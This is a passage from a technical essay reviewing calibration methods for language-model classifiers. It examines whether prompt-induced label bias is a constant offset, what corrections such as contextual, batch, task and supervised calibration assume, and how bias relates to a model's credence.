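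Arithmetic largely explains this boundary. If the texts' scores average 6 and range from 4 to 8, a prior share of 0.4 means the fillers score 2.4, and subtracting this leaves every text above zero. With a share of 0.9, the correction subtracts 5.4, and the texts fall on both sides of zero. If the scores follow a bell curve with 95% of them above zero, the share must be at least 0.49 for a fifth of them to fall below zero after the correction. With 99% above zero, it must be at least 0.64. A boundary near 0.55 is therefore about what we would expect, whatever causes the bias.

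Among the conditions that contextual calibration failed to repair, the median share was 0.46, so the lean on fillers was typically less than half the lean on real texts. Either "N/A" was not neutral, or the prompt shifted predictions for it less than predictions for real texts.

Varying the number of demonstrations helps to separate these explanations. For LLaDA-8B-Base with the answers "positive" and "negative", contextual calibration kept the share of "positive" at 56% to 61% with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24, every answer was "positive" again. With "new" and "old", the share of "new" after calibration fell from 40% at eight demonstrations to 6.5% at 16.

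Guo and Yuan suggest that the bias from the demonstrations grew too large for a fixed subtraction to remove. By their own description, though, the subtraction is not fixed, because they score the fillers after the same demonstrations as the texts. If each prompt applied the same offset and positive slope to fillers and texts, the corrected verdicts would not depend on the prompt, and a filler that wasn't neutral would cause the same error at 16 demonstrations as at 24. Adding demonstrations therefore seems to have moved the scores of the real reviews further than those of the fillers. This inference is uncertain because Guo and Yuan averaged the probabilities of three fillers, which could account for part of the change if the fillers' own scores differ widely. Even if the inference is right, it shows only that reviews and fillers moved by different amounts, not that some reviews moved more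 than others.

The fillers did even worse with four classes. Guo and Yuan ran a preregistered extension on news articles, using 12 sets of four label words and two more models. Subtracting the average scores repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired 49.

In diffusion models, the label log-odds can also differ from the final answer, because the log-odds come from a single pass and the model produces its answer over several rounds. The shares of answers from the two differed by less than 10 percentage points in 88% of 1,502 conditions across all five models. But when Guo and Yuan added the filler correction at every round, it cleanly repaired only four of 96 conditions. With the labels "true" and "false", LLaDA-8B-Instruct's single-pass scores classified 65% to 94% of texts correctly, but its written answers were mostly "true".

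### How far a correction transfers

If a model itself favors "yes" or "no", one constant might correct the bias in every task. In a 2025 cognitive-science paper, *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested this while studying whether models share the human tendency to say yes. They used 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), half of them instruction-tuned. One dataset had 2,100 questions about properties, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?". The other had 2,056 questions about a situation described in one sentence, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao makes Yan's job easier. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions in each dataset.

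They found no general tendency to say "yes". When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the property questions, but three leaned toward "no" on the situations. Adding an instruction and two examples changed the MPT models' slight lean toward "yes" on the property questions to a lean toward "no".

Bhatt and Ivanova then compared two constant corrections. The *generic* correction subtracts the scores that "Yes" and "No" receive at the start of a text, with no question before them. The *specific* correction uses the shift that makes the average scores of "Yes" and "No" equal on 80% of a dataset's questions, and applies it to the remaining 20%. They rotated the split so that each question was in the 20% once.

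The table gives relative changes in the models' mean bias and accuracy. A change of −100% in bias means the bias disappeared, and −200% means it reversed direction and kept the same size.

| Prompt and dataset | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, properties | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Question only, situations | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
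| With examples, properties | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| With examples, situations | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The generic correction overshot in three cases and fell short in the fourth. Its failure on bare questions is the most informative, because those prompts had no instructions or examples that could add a lean. A model's preference between "Yes" and "No" as the first word of a text evidently predicts its preference after a question poorly. The specific correction nearly removed the average lean in every case, but any constant fitted to a balanced dataset can do that if the test questions resemble those used for fitting.

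The two datasets also allow a rough version of the difference test. With bare questions, the models were more biased toward "yes" on properties than on situations. With examples, the bias was similar on both datasets. If the examples had added the same offset to all questions, the gap in log-odds would have remained. However, the two datasets had different examples, and the bias measure counts verdicts, so an equal shift in log-odds could change more verdicts on one dataset than on the other.

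In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested transfer on a larger scale, using ten datasets and 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained the question alone, the question with an instruction, or the question with an instruction and two examples. Prompts for the entailment datasets always included an instruction. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the constants for one combination of model, dataset and format, then tested them after changing one of the three. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and balance that newly estimated constants would have given.

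| What changed | Successful transfers | Mean change in accuracy, all transfers | Mean change in distance from an even split, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 points | −0.025 |
| Model, within a family | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 points | +0.030 |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 points | +0.014 |

On average, constants from another model or prompt format made the answers slightly less balanced and did not improve accuracy. This is consistent with a constant offset, since b(C) can differ between prompts and between models. The failed transfers between datasets look more like evidence against a constant offset. Some of them may have failed because the prompt context also changed, since Bhatt and Ivanova wrote separate examples for each of the four yes-no datasets and some prompts included these examples. But this can't be the only reason, because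 transfers between yes-no datasets also did poorly for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt was only the question.

They also found that a correction could transfer well from one dataset to another but badly in the opposite direction. This is compatible with an offset that is constant within each dataset. If the offset is 1 on one dataset and 3 on the other, a correction estimated on either dataset is off by 2 when applied to the other, but that error changes more verdicts on the dataset with more scores near the threshold.

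The same experiment could provide a cleaner test, because the instruction for yes-no questions was identical in all four datasets. If adding the instruction shifts every question equally, then for a given model, the constants with and without it should differ by the same amount in each dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova publish the success rates of the transfers but not the constants.

### Demonstrations that tie a label to a feature of the text

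A prompt can also bias a model without making it favor either label overall. If all the negative demonstrations are short and all the positive ones are long, the model may learn to call long texts positive. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) built such prompts from seven two-label datasets and tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B. Prompts usually had 16 demonstrations, the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other. They split the test texts into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each class in each group.

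Schoch and Ji found that accuracy was lower for texts whose length did not match the demonstrations of their own class. The effect generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and grew with more. On one entailment dataset, an average length difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. In one model family, ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

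In Schoch and Ji's experiments, accuracy was higher on long texts than on short ones for one class, and the reverse held for the other class. A constant offset would not produce this pattern, because moving the threshold raises accuracy for one class and lowers it for the other at every length. When they drew demonstrations at random, the gap between short and long texts was smaller for Llama 3 on a paraphrase dataset, which suggests that the gap was not only due to long texts being harder to classify.

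No constant offset can remove such a bias. If, for example, the demonstrations have taught the model that short reviews are negative and long ones positive, it might score short reviews 2 points too low and long ones 2 points too high. Adding 2 to every score would then correct the short reviews but leave the long ones 4 points too high.

| Review | Unbiased log-odds | Push | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
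| Short, positive | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Long, positive | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Short, negative | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Long, negative | −1 | +2 | 1 |

The model classifies two of the four reviews correctly. The long negative review scores higher than the short positive one, so any constant that raised the short positive review above zero would leave the long negative review above zero too. The best constant therefore gets three right, and multiplying the scores by a positive slope can't help because it preserves their order. The average score is 0, so batch calibration would subtract nothing. The model also gives each label equally often, so a measure of bias based on answer shares would show no bias. Removing this bias takes separate corrections for short and long reviews, which requires knowing that length is the problem.

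In the Bayesian decomposition, such demonstrations change how probable a long text is under each label but not the expected share of each label. Whether to call the result a bias depends on the texts to be classified. Schoch and Ji point out that length is a useful clue in some tasks, such as identifying authors, and an artifact of data collection in others.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied what a model does when two rules fit the demonstrations equally well. One prompt labelled positive film reviews "1" and negative restaurant reviews "0", so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then gave two GPT-3 models 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often the answer followed each rule. The test texts were balanced, so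 a model that always gave the same label would score 50% on both rules. They had also applied contextual calibration.

Strong preferences remained. The label on pairs of sentences from government documents or telephone conversations could stand for entailment or for the source. The original GPT-3 followed the source 89.1% of the time and entailment only 10.9%. No other constant would have made it a good judge of entailment, because moving the threshold in either direction can add correct verdicts for only one of the two classes, entailment or non-entailment. Starting from 10.9%, even the best threshold could not have raised accuracy above 61%.

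The instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-002, mostly followed entailment on the same task. When Si and colleagues replaced the labels "0" and "1" with words related to the source, the share of its answers that followed the source rose from 39.5% to 97.7%. In the comparison of government documents with fiction, the share rose from 28.7% to 95.5%.

The gains of 58.2 and 66.8 percentage points rule out a constant offset between the two prompts, even without the log-odds. An offset moves verdicts in only one direction, for example from "fiction" to "government", so on a balanced set it can correct at most half of them, a gain of 50 points. The new label words must therefore have raised some scores and lowered others. Adding a positive slope doesn't raise the 50-point limit, because the verdicts would still depend on a single threshold.

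However, the new words also specified the task, so much of the change was a correct response to a clearer prompt. The result refutes the idea that prompts in general act by adding constants, but it is weaker evidence about changes that leave the task the same, such as reordering the demonstrations.

### Measuring the interaction itself

The most direct evidence would come from scoring many inputs under many prompts and splitting the log-odds into four parts:

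s(x, C) = μ + α(x) + β(C) + γ(x, C)

Here μ is the overall average, α(x) is how far an input's average lies from μ, and β(C) is the same for a prompt. The remainder, γ(x, C), is called the *interaction*. A constant offset requires γ to be zero everywhere, while differences in slope make γ proportional to α(x) under each prompt. With human raters, some of the remainder would be random error, but a language model's log-odds from a single pass are the same each time, apart from rounding, so nearly all of the remainder would be real interaction.

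*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 prompt templates with 500 items from each of five datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions. Across 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the template usually affected the logits more than the question did. This result alone does not show that each template affected all questions equally.

Their focus on the correct answer's score also complicates the comparison. If a template raises the logits of all four letters by 5, that score changes a lot, but the model's answer stays the same. If a template favors the letter A by a constant amount, it raises the correct answer's score only on questions where A is correct, so a constant offset would look like an interaction between the template and the question.

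Liu and Chu also give a mathematical reason to doubt that the shift is exactly constant. For two similar prompts, they approximate the change in an answer's log probability as

Δ log p ≈ ∇log p(h₀) · Δh

where h₀ is the network's internal representation of one full prompt and Δh is the difference between the two representations. Both terms depend on the question as well as the template. They could still give nearly the same product for every question, but nothing in the formula requires it.

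*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes interactions between items and prompt wordings, but for evaluation scores rather than label log-odds. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) estimates 31 effects by combining every person with every model, template and answer format. Its data are expected ratings on a bounded scale. Near either end of the scale, the same shift in log-odds changes the rating less, so a constant offset in log-odds would appear as an interaction.

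*Brittlebench* (2026) records only whether each answer is right and treats prompt changes as belonging to individual items. It therefore combines a prompt's average effect and its interaction with the item into a single number.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a log-odds scale, but it compares models instead of prompts and predicts whether each answer is correct. For a group of 100 models, it first allowed for a separate effect of each answer in each task. Adding interactions between models and items then reduced the prediction error (log loss) on withheld responses from 0.3538 to 0.3320. Models therefore differ in ways that overall ability, item difficulty and answer preferences do not capture. It remains open whether the same is true of prompts given to a single model.

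The control runs by Wang and colleagues, which compared log-odds with and without an added phrase, are still closer to the difference test than any of these studies.

### Models that remain untested

Researchers cannot run such experiments on many widely used models, because the providers do not release token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. Some providers that still release probabilities now give them for fewer tokens.

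*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained the log-odds of "yes" against "no" from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed models it tried returned nothing usable. The log-odds could not be calculated for a few of GPT-4o-mini's answers because "yes" or "no" was missing from the returned list of most probable tokens. An answer is most likely to be missing when the model strongly prefers the other one, so excluding these cases would make the bias look smaller and more uniform across inputs than it is.

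A model can instead write down its probabilities, as *System1-Arena* (2026) asks closed models to do. But these written probabilities are also answers to a prompt, with their own biases, and may differ from the token probabilities. Converting them to log-odds also magnifies rounding errors near 0 and 1. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6, while 0.999 becomes 6.9. If a model leaves out an option, *System1-Arena* gives that option a probability of 0, which makes its log-odds infinite.

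Bhatt and Ivanova suggest asking the same question many times and counting the answers, though they expect this to be less precise. With n samples, the standard error of the estimated log-odds of an answer with probability p is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). For 100 samples, it is 0.2 when p is 0.5 but 0.7 when p is 0.98, which is as large as many of the shifts an experiment would need to detect. Testing 200 inputs under two prompts, with 100 samples each, would take 40,000 answers.

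Models that reason before they answer pose a different problem, even when their probabilities are public. Once a model has written "so the review is positive", it will almost certainly give "positive" as its label. The log-odds at that point mostly show that the model repeats its own conclusion. The prompt may already have influenced the verdict through the reasoning r, and the probability that matters is an average over everything the model might have written:

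P(y | x, C) = Σ_r P(r | x, C) P(y | r, x, C)

A single pass through the network can't compute this sum, so an experimenter has to generate many chains of reasoning for each input under each prompt and count the verdicts. This loses precision in the same way as sampling short answers, and it takes far more compute per answer.

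## Corrections that vary with the input

If a prompt shifts some inputs more than others, a correction that adapts to each input should work better than one that subtracts the same amount from every input. Several methods adapt in this way or fit a slope, and their developers report better results than with contextual or batch calibration. Such a gain is evidence of input-dependent bias only if no constant correction could have matched it and the method did not also learn something new about the task.

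### Subtracting how likely the answer was anyway

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied multiple-choice questions whose answers are phrases. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is equally good but isn't on the list, so "Whirlpool bath" can lose to a more common phrase that is wrong. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) allows for this by measuring how much more probable an answer becomes once the model has read the question:

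PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic values for P(y), the probability of an answer with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore used the answer's probability after a short string that suits the task, such as "because" for questions about causes:

domain PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | domain string)

To see what this removes, one can split the probability of an answer into two factors:

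P(y | x) = P(idea | x) × P(wording | idea, x)

GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two mean nearly the same. Domain PMI subtracts each answer's log probability after the domain string alone, here "because", so it cancels this difference if the second wording is also 4 points less probable there. But it also subtracts the log probability of the idea itself after the domain string, which may be useful knowledge. For the largest GPT-3, domain PMI raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on ARC Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the answers in ARC Easy, where a phrase that is probable even without the question is often correct.

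When the label names are fixed, the domain string gives one number per label, so domain PMI subtracts a constant offset, as contextual calibration does. When each question has its own answer options, the amount subtracted changes from question to question, but it depends only on the wording of the option. On five datasets with fixed labels and two sizes of GPT-3, domain PMI beat the published results of contextual calibration in nine of ten cases. Both methods subtract constants on these datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bias varies with the input.

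A per-query form of PMI replaces the domain string with something that depends on the input. Guo and Yuan's version subtracts the score of the same text without demonstrations, but it fixed few of the conditions where a model gave nearly every text the same label. A more successful version uses parts of the input.

### Comparing a pair of texts with each half

Entailment tasks pair a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, argue that models often judge such pairs from one half alone. Their method runs the prompt on the whole pair, on the premise alone and on the hypothesis alone, and chooses the label y with the highest value of

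p(y | both) × log [ p(y | both)² / (p(y | premise) p(y | hypothesis)) ]

It needs no labelled data but takes two extra runs per input. With two labels, the logarithm by itself would give "entailment" whenever

s(both, C) > ½ [s(premise, C) + s(hypothesis, C)]

The reference point for each pair is therefore the average log-odds of its two halves, shifted slightly by the factor in front of the logarithm. If the halves alone give "entailment" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold for the pair is 0.75 without the factor and about 0.73 with it.

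If the prompt adds the same offset to the pair and to each half, that offset appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. A positive slope cancels too. Task calibration can therefore improve accuracy even when the bias is constant, so the relevant comparison is with a method that subtracts a constant.

Li and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models without demonstrations on 13 datasets. The table averages their published scores, which are Macro-F1 for five datasets on stance detection (whether a text supports a claim) and accuracy for the rest.

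| Mean of 13 datasets | Uncorrected | Domain PMI | Batch | Task | Batch, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 42.3 | 40.9 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 57.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 67.9 |

Task calibration beat batch calibration in 32 of the 39 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the margins are based on few items. Mistral's largest gain, from 64.3% to 82.1%, was a difference of ten items on an entailment set of 56.

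The last column is more informative. For it, Li and colleagues applied batch calibration to the scores of the pairs and of each half, then applied task calibration. This combination and batch calibration alone both remove the average lean, so they differ mainly in the part of the correction that varies from pair to pair. The combination did better in 38 of 39 cases, by about four points on average. A better constant than the batch average might close some of that gap, but it would have to do so on nearly every dataset.

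This is good evidence that the models' errors vary with the input in a way that the halves of each pair partly predict, but weaker evidence that the prompt causes the variation. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to spurious associations between texts and labels, which a model could have learned in training and could show under any prompt. To connect the gain with the prompt, one would check whether task calibration makes the scores of individual pairs agree more closely across prompts. Li and colleagues tried five templates on four datasets, but they report the mean and spread of performance, which can stay stable while individual scores change.

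In the same study, over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers on a set of science questions matched the answer it gave when shown only the hypothesis. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the bias depends on the input's content, because a constant bias toward one label would push both answers in the same direction and produce the same match.

The correction also makes many right answers wrong. It fixed 61% of Phi-3's errors on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Since 27.3% of the original answers were wrong, these fixes alone would have raised accuracy by almost 17 points, but it rose by only 5.8, from 72.7% to 78.5%. The correction must therefore have turned about 15% of the originally right answers wrong, which lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The score for one half of a pair is evidently a noisy estimate of the bias on the whole pair.

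Li and colleagues extended task calibration to single texts by adding a fixed claim, such as "the text expresses hate speech." The claim-only score is then the same for every input, and only the text-only score varies. On one hate-speech dataset, Mistral scored 70.9 with task calibration and 56.2 with batch calibration. On film reviews, however, Phi-3 scored slightly higher with domain-context calibration, which applies a constant offset, than with task calibration (89.8 against 89.0).

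### Demonstrations that change with every query

Some systems pick new demonstrations for each query, choosing ones that resemble it. For these systems, *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* uses the demonstrations to estimate the offset, without running extra inputs through each new prompt.

The model reads the demonstrations in order, so just before each label it has already assigned that label a probability. The *surprise* of demonstration j is

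−log p(y_j | x_j, earlier demonstrations)

A label with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. The paper inserted single demonstrations into fixed prompts on four two-label datasets and used batch calibration to estimate the resulting lean toward one label. More surprising positive examples moved the lean further toward "positive", and surprising negative examples moved it toward "negative".

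For the correction, the method collects a signed value for every label at every demonstration. The sign records whether that label was the true one. A small recurrent network reads the sequence and produces one adjustment per label, a_k(C), which the method adds to the log probability:

log p_corrected(k | x, C) = log p(k | x, C) + a_k(C)

The network learns from labelled queries, but its correction depends on the demonstrations, not on the query's text. Two queries with the same demonstrations would receive the same correction, so it is still a constant offset for each prompt.

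The paper compared it with other corrections on eight datasets, using three demonstrations that shared many words with the query.

| Mean accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Contextual, measured for each query's prompt | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Batch, one offset for all queries | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Batch, measured for each query's prompt | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| Surprise calibration | 78.7 | 81.0 |

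Surprisingly, measuring each prompt's offset separately did no better than a single average. For the smaller model, it scored much higher on MNLI, an entailment task (79.1% against 72.4%), but lower on spam detection in YouTube comments (77.0% against 86.7%). The search for similar examples may be responsible. If a comment's closest matches are all spam, the comment is more likely to be spam, so a bias toward that label is partly justified. Subtracting the prompt's measured offset removes the justified part as well.

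Surprise calibration can learn from its labelled data how much of the lean to keep. It may also use the demonstrations' labels as votes, since the signs of the surprise values reveal them. An ablation (a test with one component removed) supports this reading. Setting the size of every surprise value to 1 and keeping only the signs lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three datasets and raised it by 0.7 on MNLI. Most of the gain over the uncorrected model remained on MNLI, paraphrases and QNLI. A useful control would add a simple vote of the retrieved labels to batch calibration. If that did equally well, the gain would come from the examples' resemblance to the query rather than a better estimate of the bias.

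### Fitting slopes to labelled examples

The correction can be fitted directly if labelled examples are available. *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (Abbas, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes *linear probe calibration*, which keeps the contextual calibration formula, softmax(Ap + b), but makes A a full matrix and trains both A and b on labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. For 14 classes, A and b contain 210 numbers in total. Abbas and colleagues allowed up to 300 extra examples, though fewer than 30 were enough on most datasets.

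With two labels, the matrix is hardly more flexible than an offset. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the difference between the two outputs reduces to αp₊ + β for some numbers α and β. If α is positive, the map only moves the threshold, as an offset does. On film reviews without demonstrations, GPT-J got 66.3% right uncorrected, 58.0% with contextual calibration and 74.3% with the fitted map. A well-chosen constant offset would very likely have matched the fitted map's accuracy.

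Averaged over seven datasets, the fitted map beat contextual calibration for all three models tested. Its lead shrank as the prompt gained demonstrations. For Llama 2 13B, the lead was 8.0 points without demonstrations, 4.5 with one, 3.3 with four and 1.3 with eight. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* compares linear probe calibration with a stronger constant, the batch average, on the same eight tasks. The fitted map led by 0.3 points for the smaller Qwen model and 0.8 for the larger. Seven of the eight tasks have two labels, so the arithmetic predicts a small difference. On MNLI, the only task with three labels, the leads were 1.1 and 2.2 points.

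The fitted map had a clearer effect on confidence. For GPT-J on film reviews, the expected calibration error was 0.059 before correction, 0.197 after contextual calibration and 0.046 after the fitted map. Part of this difference arises because the published formula for contextual calibration compresses high probabilities, whereas a free matrix can stretch them again.

*Supervised calibration*, the method of Gundem and colleagues, works on log-odds and has a slope for each label:

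L_k = w_k m_k + b_k

Here m_k is the model's log-odds of label k against a reference label, and L_k is the corrected value. The method needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations. It builds smaller prompts from some of them, asks the model to classify the others, and fits w and b to their known labels. For a new input, it averages the corrected predictions from several of these smaller prompts.

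A negative slope can reverse the order of a model's scores, which no offset can do. Suppose a model gives "Beautiful film" log-odds of −1 for "positive" and "Subpar acting" +2. Both verdicts are wrong, and adding a constant can correct at most one of them because the bad review will still score higher than the good one. Multiplying by −1 gives 1 and −2, which corrects both. Gundem and colleagues give a schematic example in which shifting a classifier's threshold raises its accuracy from 30% to 50%, while reversing the order of its scores raises it to 80%.

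But their method restricts such reversals. To keep the fit close to the original model, it requires the average of w_k / √(w_k² + b_k²), taken over all labels except the reference, to be at least τ, a number between 0 and 1. With two labels, the average has a single term, so the slope can't be negative. With three or more, a slope can be negative only if the other labels' terms are large enough to keep the average at or above τ.

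The large gain on film reviews with five grades, which Gundem and colleagues attribute to a negative slope, may have another cause. For "negative" against "very negative", the average fitted slope was −0.19 and the average offset was −1.29, so original log-odds of −2, 0 and 2 become −0.91, −1.29 and −1.67. The corrected log-odds favour "negative" only when the original log-odds are below −6.8. On these averages, the correction mostly removes the model's distinction between the two grades and rules out "negative". A large enough constant offset would produce nearly the same verdicts. The individual fits may have been true reversals, but the coefficients do not show that reversal produced the gain.

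Across nine datasets, three models and three prompt sizes, supervised calibration raised Macro-F1 by 7.1 points on average over batch calibration. Some of that gain comes from averaging over smaller prompts and from a better constant offset. Averaging over more of these prompts generally improved the scores, and the offset-only methods in the comparison did not average in this way. In an ablation, Gundem and colleagues fixed every slope at 1 and fitted only the offsets. This version beat the corrections that estimate an offset without labels, but the full version scored higher still, so the slopes also contribute.

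Even a full matrix, like prototypical calibration, treats two reviews the same way if they have the same label probabilities. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) makes the related argument that such corrections bring only limited improvement because they transform the label words' probabilities without changing how the network computes them. According to Gundem and colleagues, the paper's own method compares the network's internal state for an input with the average state for each class. This could separate the two reviews, but it is close to training a new classifier.

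### Removing a bias or learning the task

A correction that learns from labels can improve accuracy without removing any bias. Suppose a prompt asks the model to label reviews "0" or "1" without saying which means "positive". The model may rank the reviews perfectly but assign the digits the wrong way round. A correction with a negative slope fixes this by reversing the order, but only because the labelled examples show which digit means "positive". The scores alone can't show that an order is backwards, so every successful reversal involves learning something about the task.

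Abbas and colleagues ran a control on GPT-2-XL with prompts that initially contained four demonstrations. They took ten labelled examples and either fitted the map to them or added them to the prompt as further demonstrations.

| Accuracy (%) | Ten more demonstrations | Ten more, with contextual calibration | Ten used to fit the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 68.9 | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Question types | 35.9 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
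| Subjective or objective | 69.3 | 61.9 | 72.9 |

Using the examples to fit the map worked better than adding them to the prompt as demonstrations on all three datasets, including when the prompts started with eight demonstrations. Both methods had the same labels available in each column, so access to labels does not explain the difference. But the reason may be that a small model from 2019 learns little from extra demonstrations, while the fitting procedure acts directly on the model's output. Abbas and colleagues also tuned the training step size for every experiment and tried several random seeds to find better demonstrations for the fitting, which favors their method.

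Their comparison with prototypical calibration is more useful here because that method fits its clusters without labels. On GPT-J, prototypical calibration averaged 71.2% with one demonstration and 73.0% with four, while the fitted map averaged 70.3% and 72.2%. Most of the gain in those settings evidently did not require labels, though prototypical calibration used many more examples. Without demonstrations, the fitted map led by 64.6% to 59.6%, and half of that lead came from sorting questions by type, where it scored 70.7% against 53.4%. Added learning would be most valuable without demonstrations, since the prompt then contains no examples of the task.

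Two comparisons on held-out inputs would separate the explanations better. One fits an offset, then an offset with slopes, then a correction that also uses features of the input, all to the same labelled examples and without any averaging over prompts. This shows what form the model's errors take, but not whether the prompt causes them. The other changes what the correction learns from. Let s̄(x) be the model's average log-odds for input x over many prompts for the same task. For a given prompt C, one chooses a and b to minimize

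Σ_x [a s(x, C) + b − s̄(x)]²

A correction fitted in this way can remove what is peculiar to prompt C, but the fitting uses no correct answers. One can fit another correction of the same form to the true labels and compare the two. If they are equally accurate, removing the prompt's influence is enough to explain the gain. If the correction fitted to labels is clearly more accurate, the extra accuracy comes from knowledge of the task or from correcting an error that all the prompts share.

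Gundem and colleagues already use part of this idea. Their training adds a penalty when two prompts give different corrected predictions for the same input, and this penalty improved their results. But they also train on the labels, so the improvement does not distinguish between the explanations. Agreement between prompts alone would not be a sufficient target, because a slope of zero gives every input the same answer and so makes all prompts agree. Fitting to s̄(x) avoids this, since a slope of zero would fit badly wherever the average scores differ between inputs.

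## Whether the bias can be separated from an underlying credence

Averaging a model's scores over many prompts removes the effects specific to each prompt but keeps any bias they all share. The average may therefore not match the model's *credence*, its degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. If a model had a credence of 0.82 in a claim and nothing distorted its answer, its log-odds of "yes" would be log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. But a model with a different credence could also average 1.5 because of a shared bias, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine the credence.

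### A bias that every prompt shares

The unbiased score s*(x) and the bias b(x, C) enter a model's score only as a sum. One can therefore take any function h(x) of the input, subtract it from the unbiased score and add it to the bias:

s(x, C) = s*(x) + b(x, C) = [s*(x) − h(x)] + [b(x, C) + h(x)]

Every score stays the same. Equivalently, adding h(x) to the scores under every prompt doesn't change the differences between prompts. The invented scores below fit two very different accounts of what a model believes.

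| Claim | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Credence if prompt A adds no bias | Credence if prompt A adds 2 to claims about planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Danube flows through Vienna." | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "Venus has a moon." | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The model's credence that Venus has a moon could be above 50%, or it could be below 50% while every prompt biases the model toward "yes" on claims about planets. In either case, switching from prompt A to prompt B adds 1 to the scores of both claims, so the scores pass the difference test. Passing shows that the two prompts' biases differ by a constant, but each bias could still vary from claim to claim. Adding more prompts doesn't help if they also favor "yes" on claims about planets.

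Assuming a constant offset removes most of this freedom, because h must then be the same number for every claim. The scores under prompt A differ by 2, so the odds of the Danube claim are e², or about 7.4, times those of the Venus claim. The credences could still be 0.92 and 0.62 or, after subtracting another 2 from both scores, 0.62 and 0.18. If prompts can also have an unknown slope, even the ratio of the odds is uncertain. The scores then determine only the order of the claims and their relative spacing, not whether either claim is more likely true than false.

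### What each correction assumes about credence

A correction has to decide which score counts as neutral, and this decision amounts to an assumption about credence.

| Correction | Assumption about the model's credence |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | It is 0.5 for a filler such as "N/A" |
| Domain-context calibration | It averages 0.5 for random words from the task's texts |
| Batch calibration | Its log-odds average 0 over the batch |
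| Prototypical calibration | It is 0.5 where the clusters for the two classes meet |
| RBCorr | Its log-odds average 0 over a set with equal numbers of each correct answer |
| Offsets or slopes fitted to labels | It matches the correct answers as closely as the fitted formula allows |

Estimating the bias from in-domain words assumes that those words aren't evidence for any label, and estimating it from a batch assumes that the classes are equally common. Either assumption can fail, regardless of what the model believes.

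Labelled answers solve the problem of unequal classes, but they show what is true rather than what the model believes. Bhatt and Ivanova state RBCorr's assumption that an unbiased model's average log probabilities for the answers should be equal on a balanced dataset. A model with mistaken beliefs can violate this assumption without any response bias. Suppose a set contains 50 true claims and 50 false ones, and the model accepts all the true claims and 25 false ones that are popular misconceptions. If it scores +2 on every claim it accepts and −2 on every claim it rejects, its average score is 1. Subtracting this average lowers its apparent credence in each misconception from 0.88 to 0.73, even though these errors come from mistaken beliefs rather than response bias.

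This may be an improvement for someone who wants accurate answers, but it is an error for someone who wants to know what the model believes. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) similarly distinguish measuring a model's credence from eliciting a well-calibrated probability from it. Such a probability is enough to warn users about doubtful answers, but researchers who want models to be honest about their own confidence need the credence itself.

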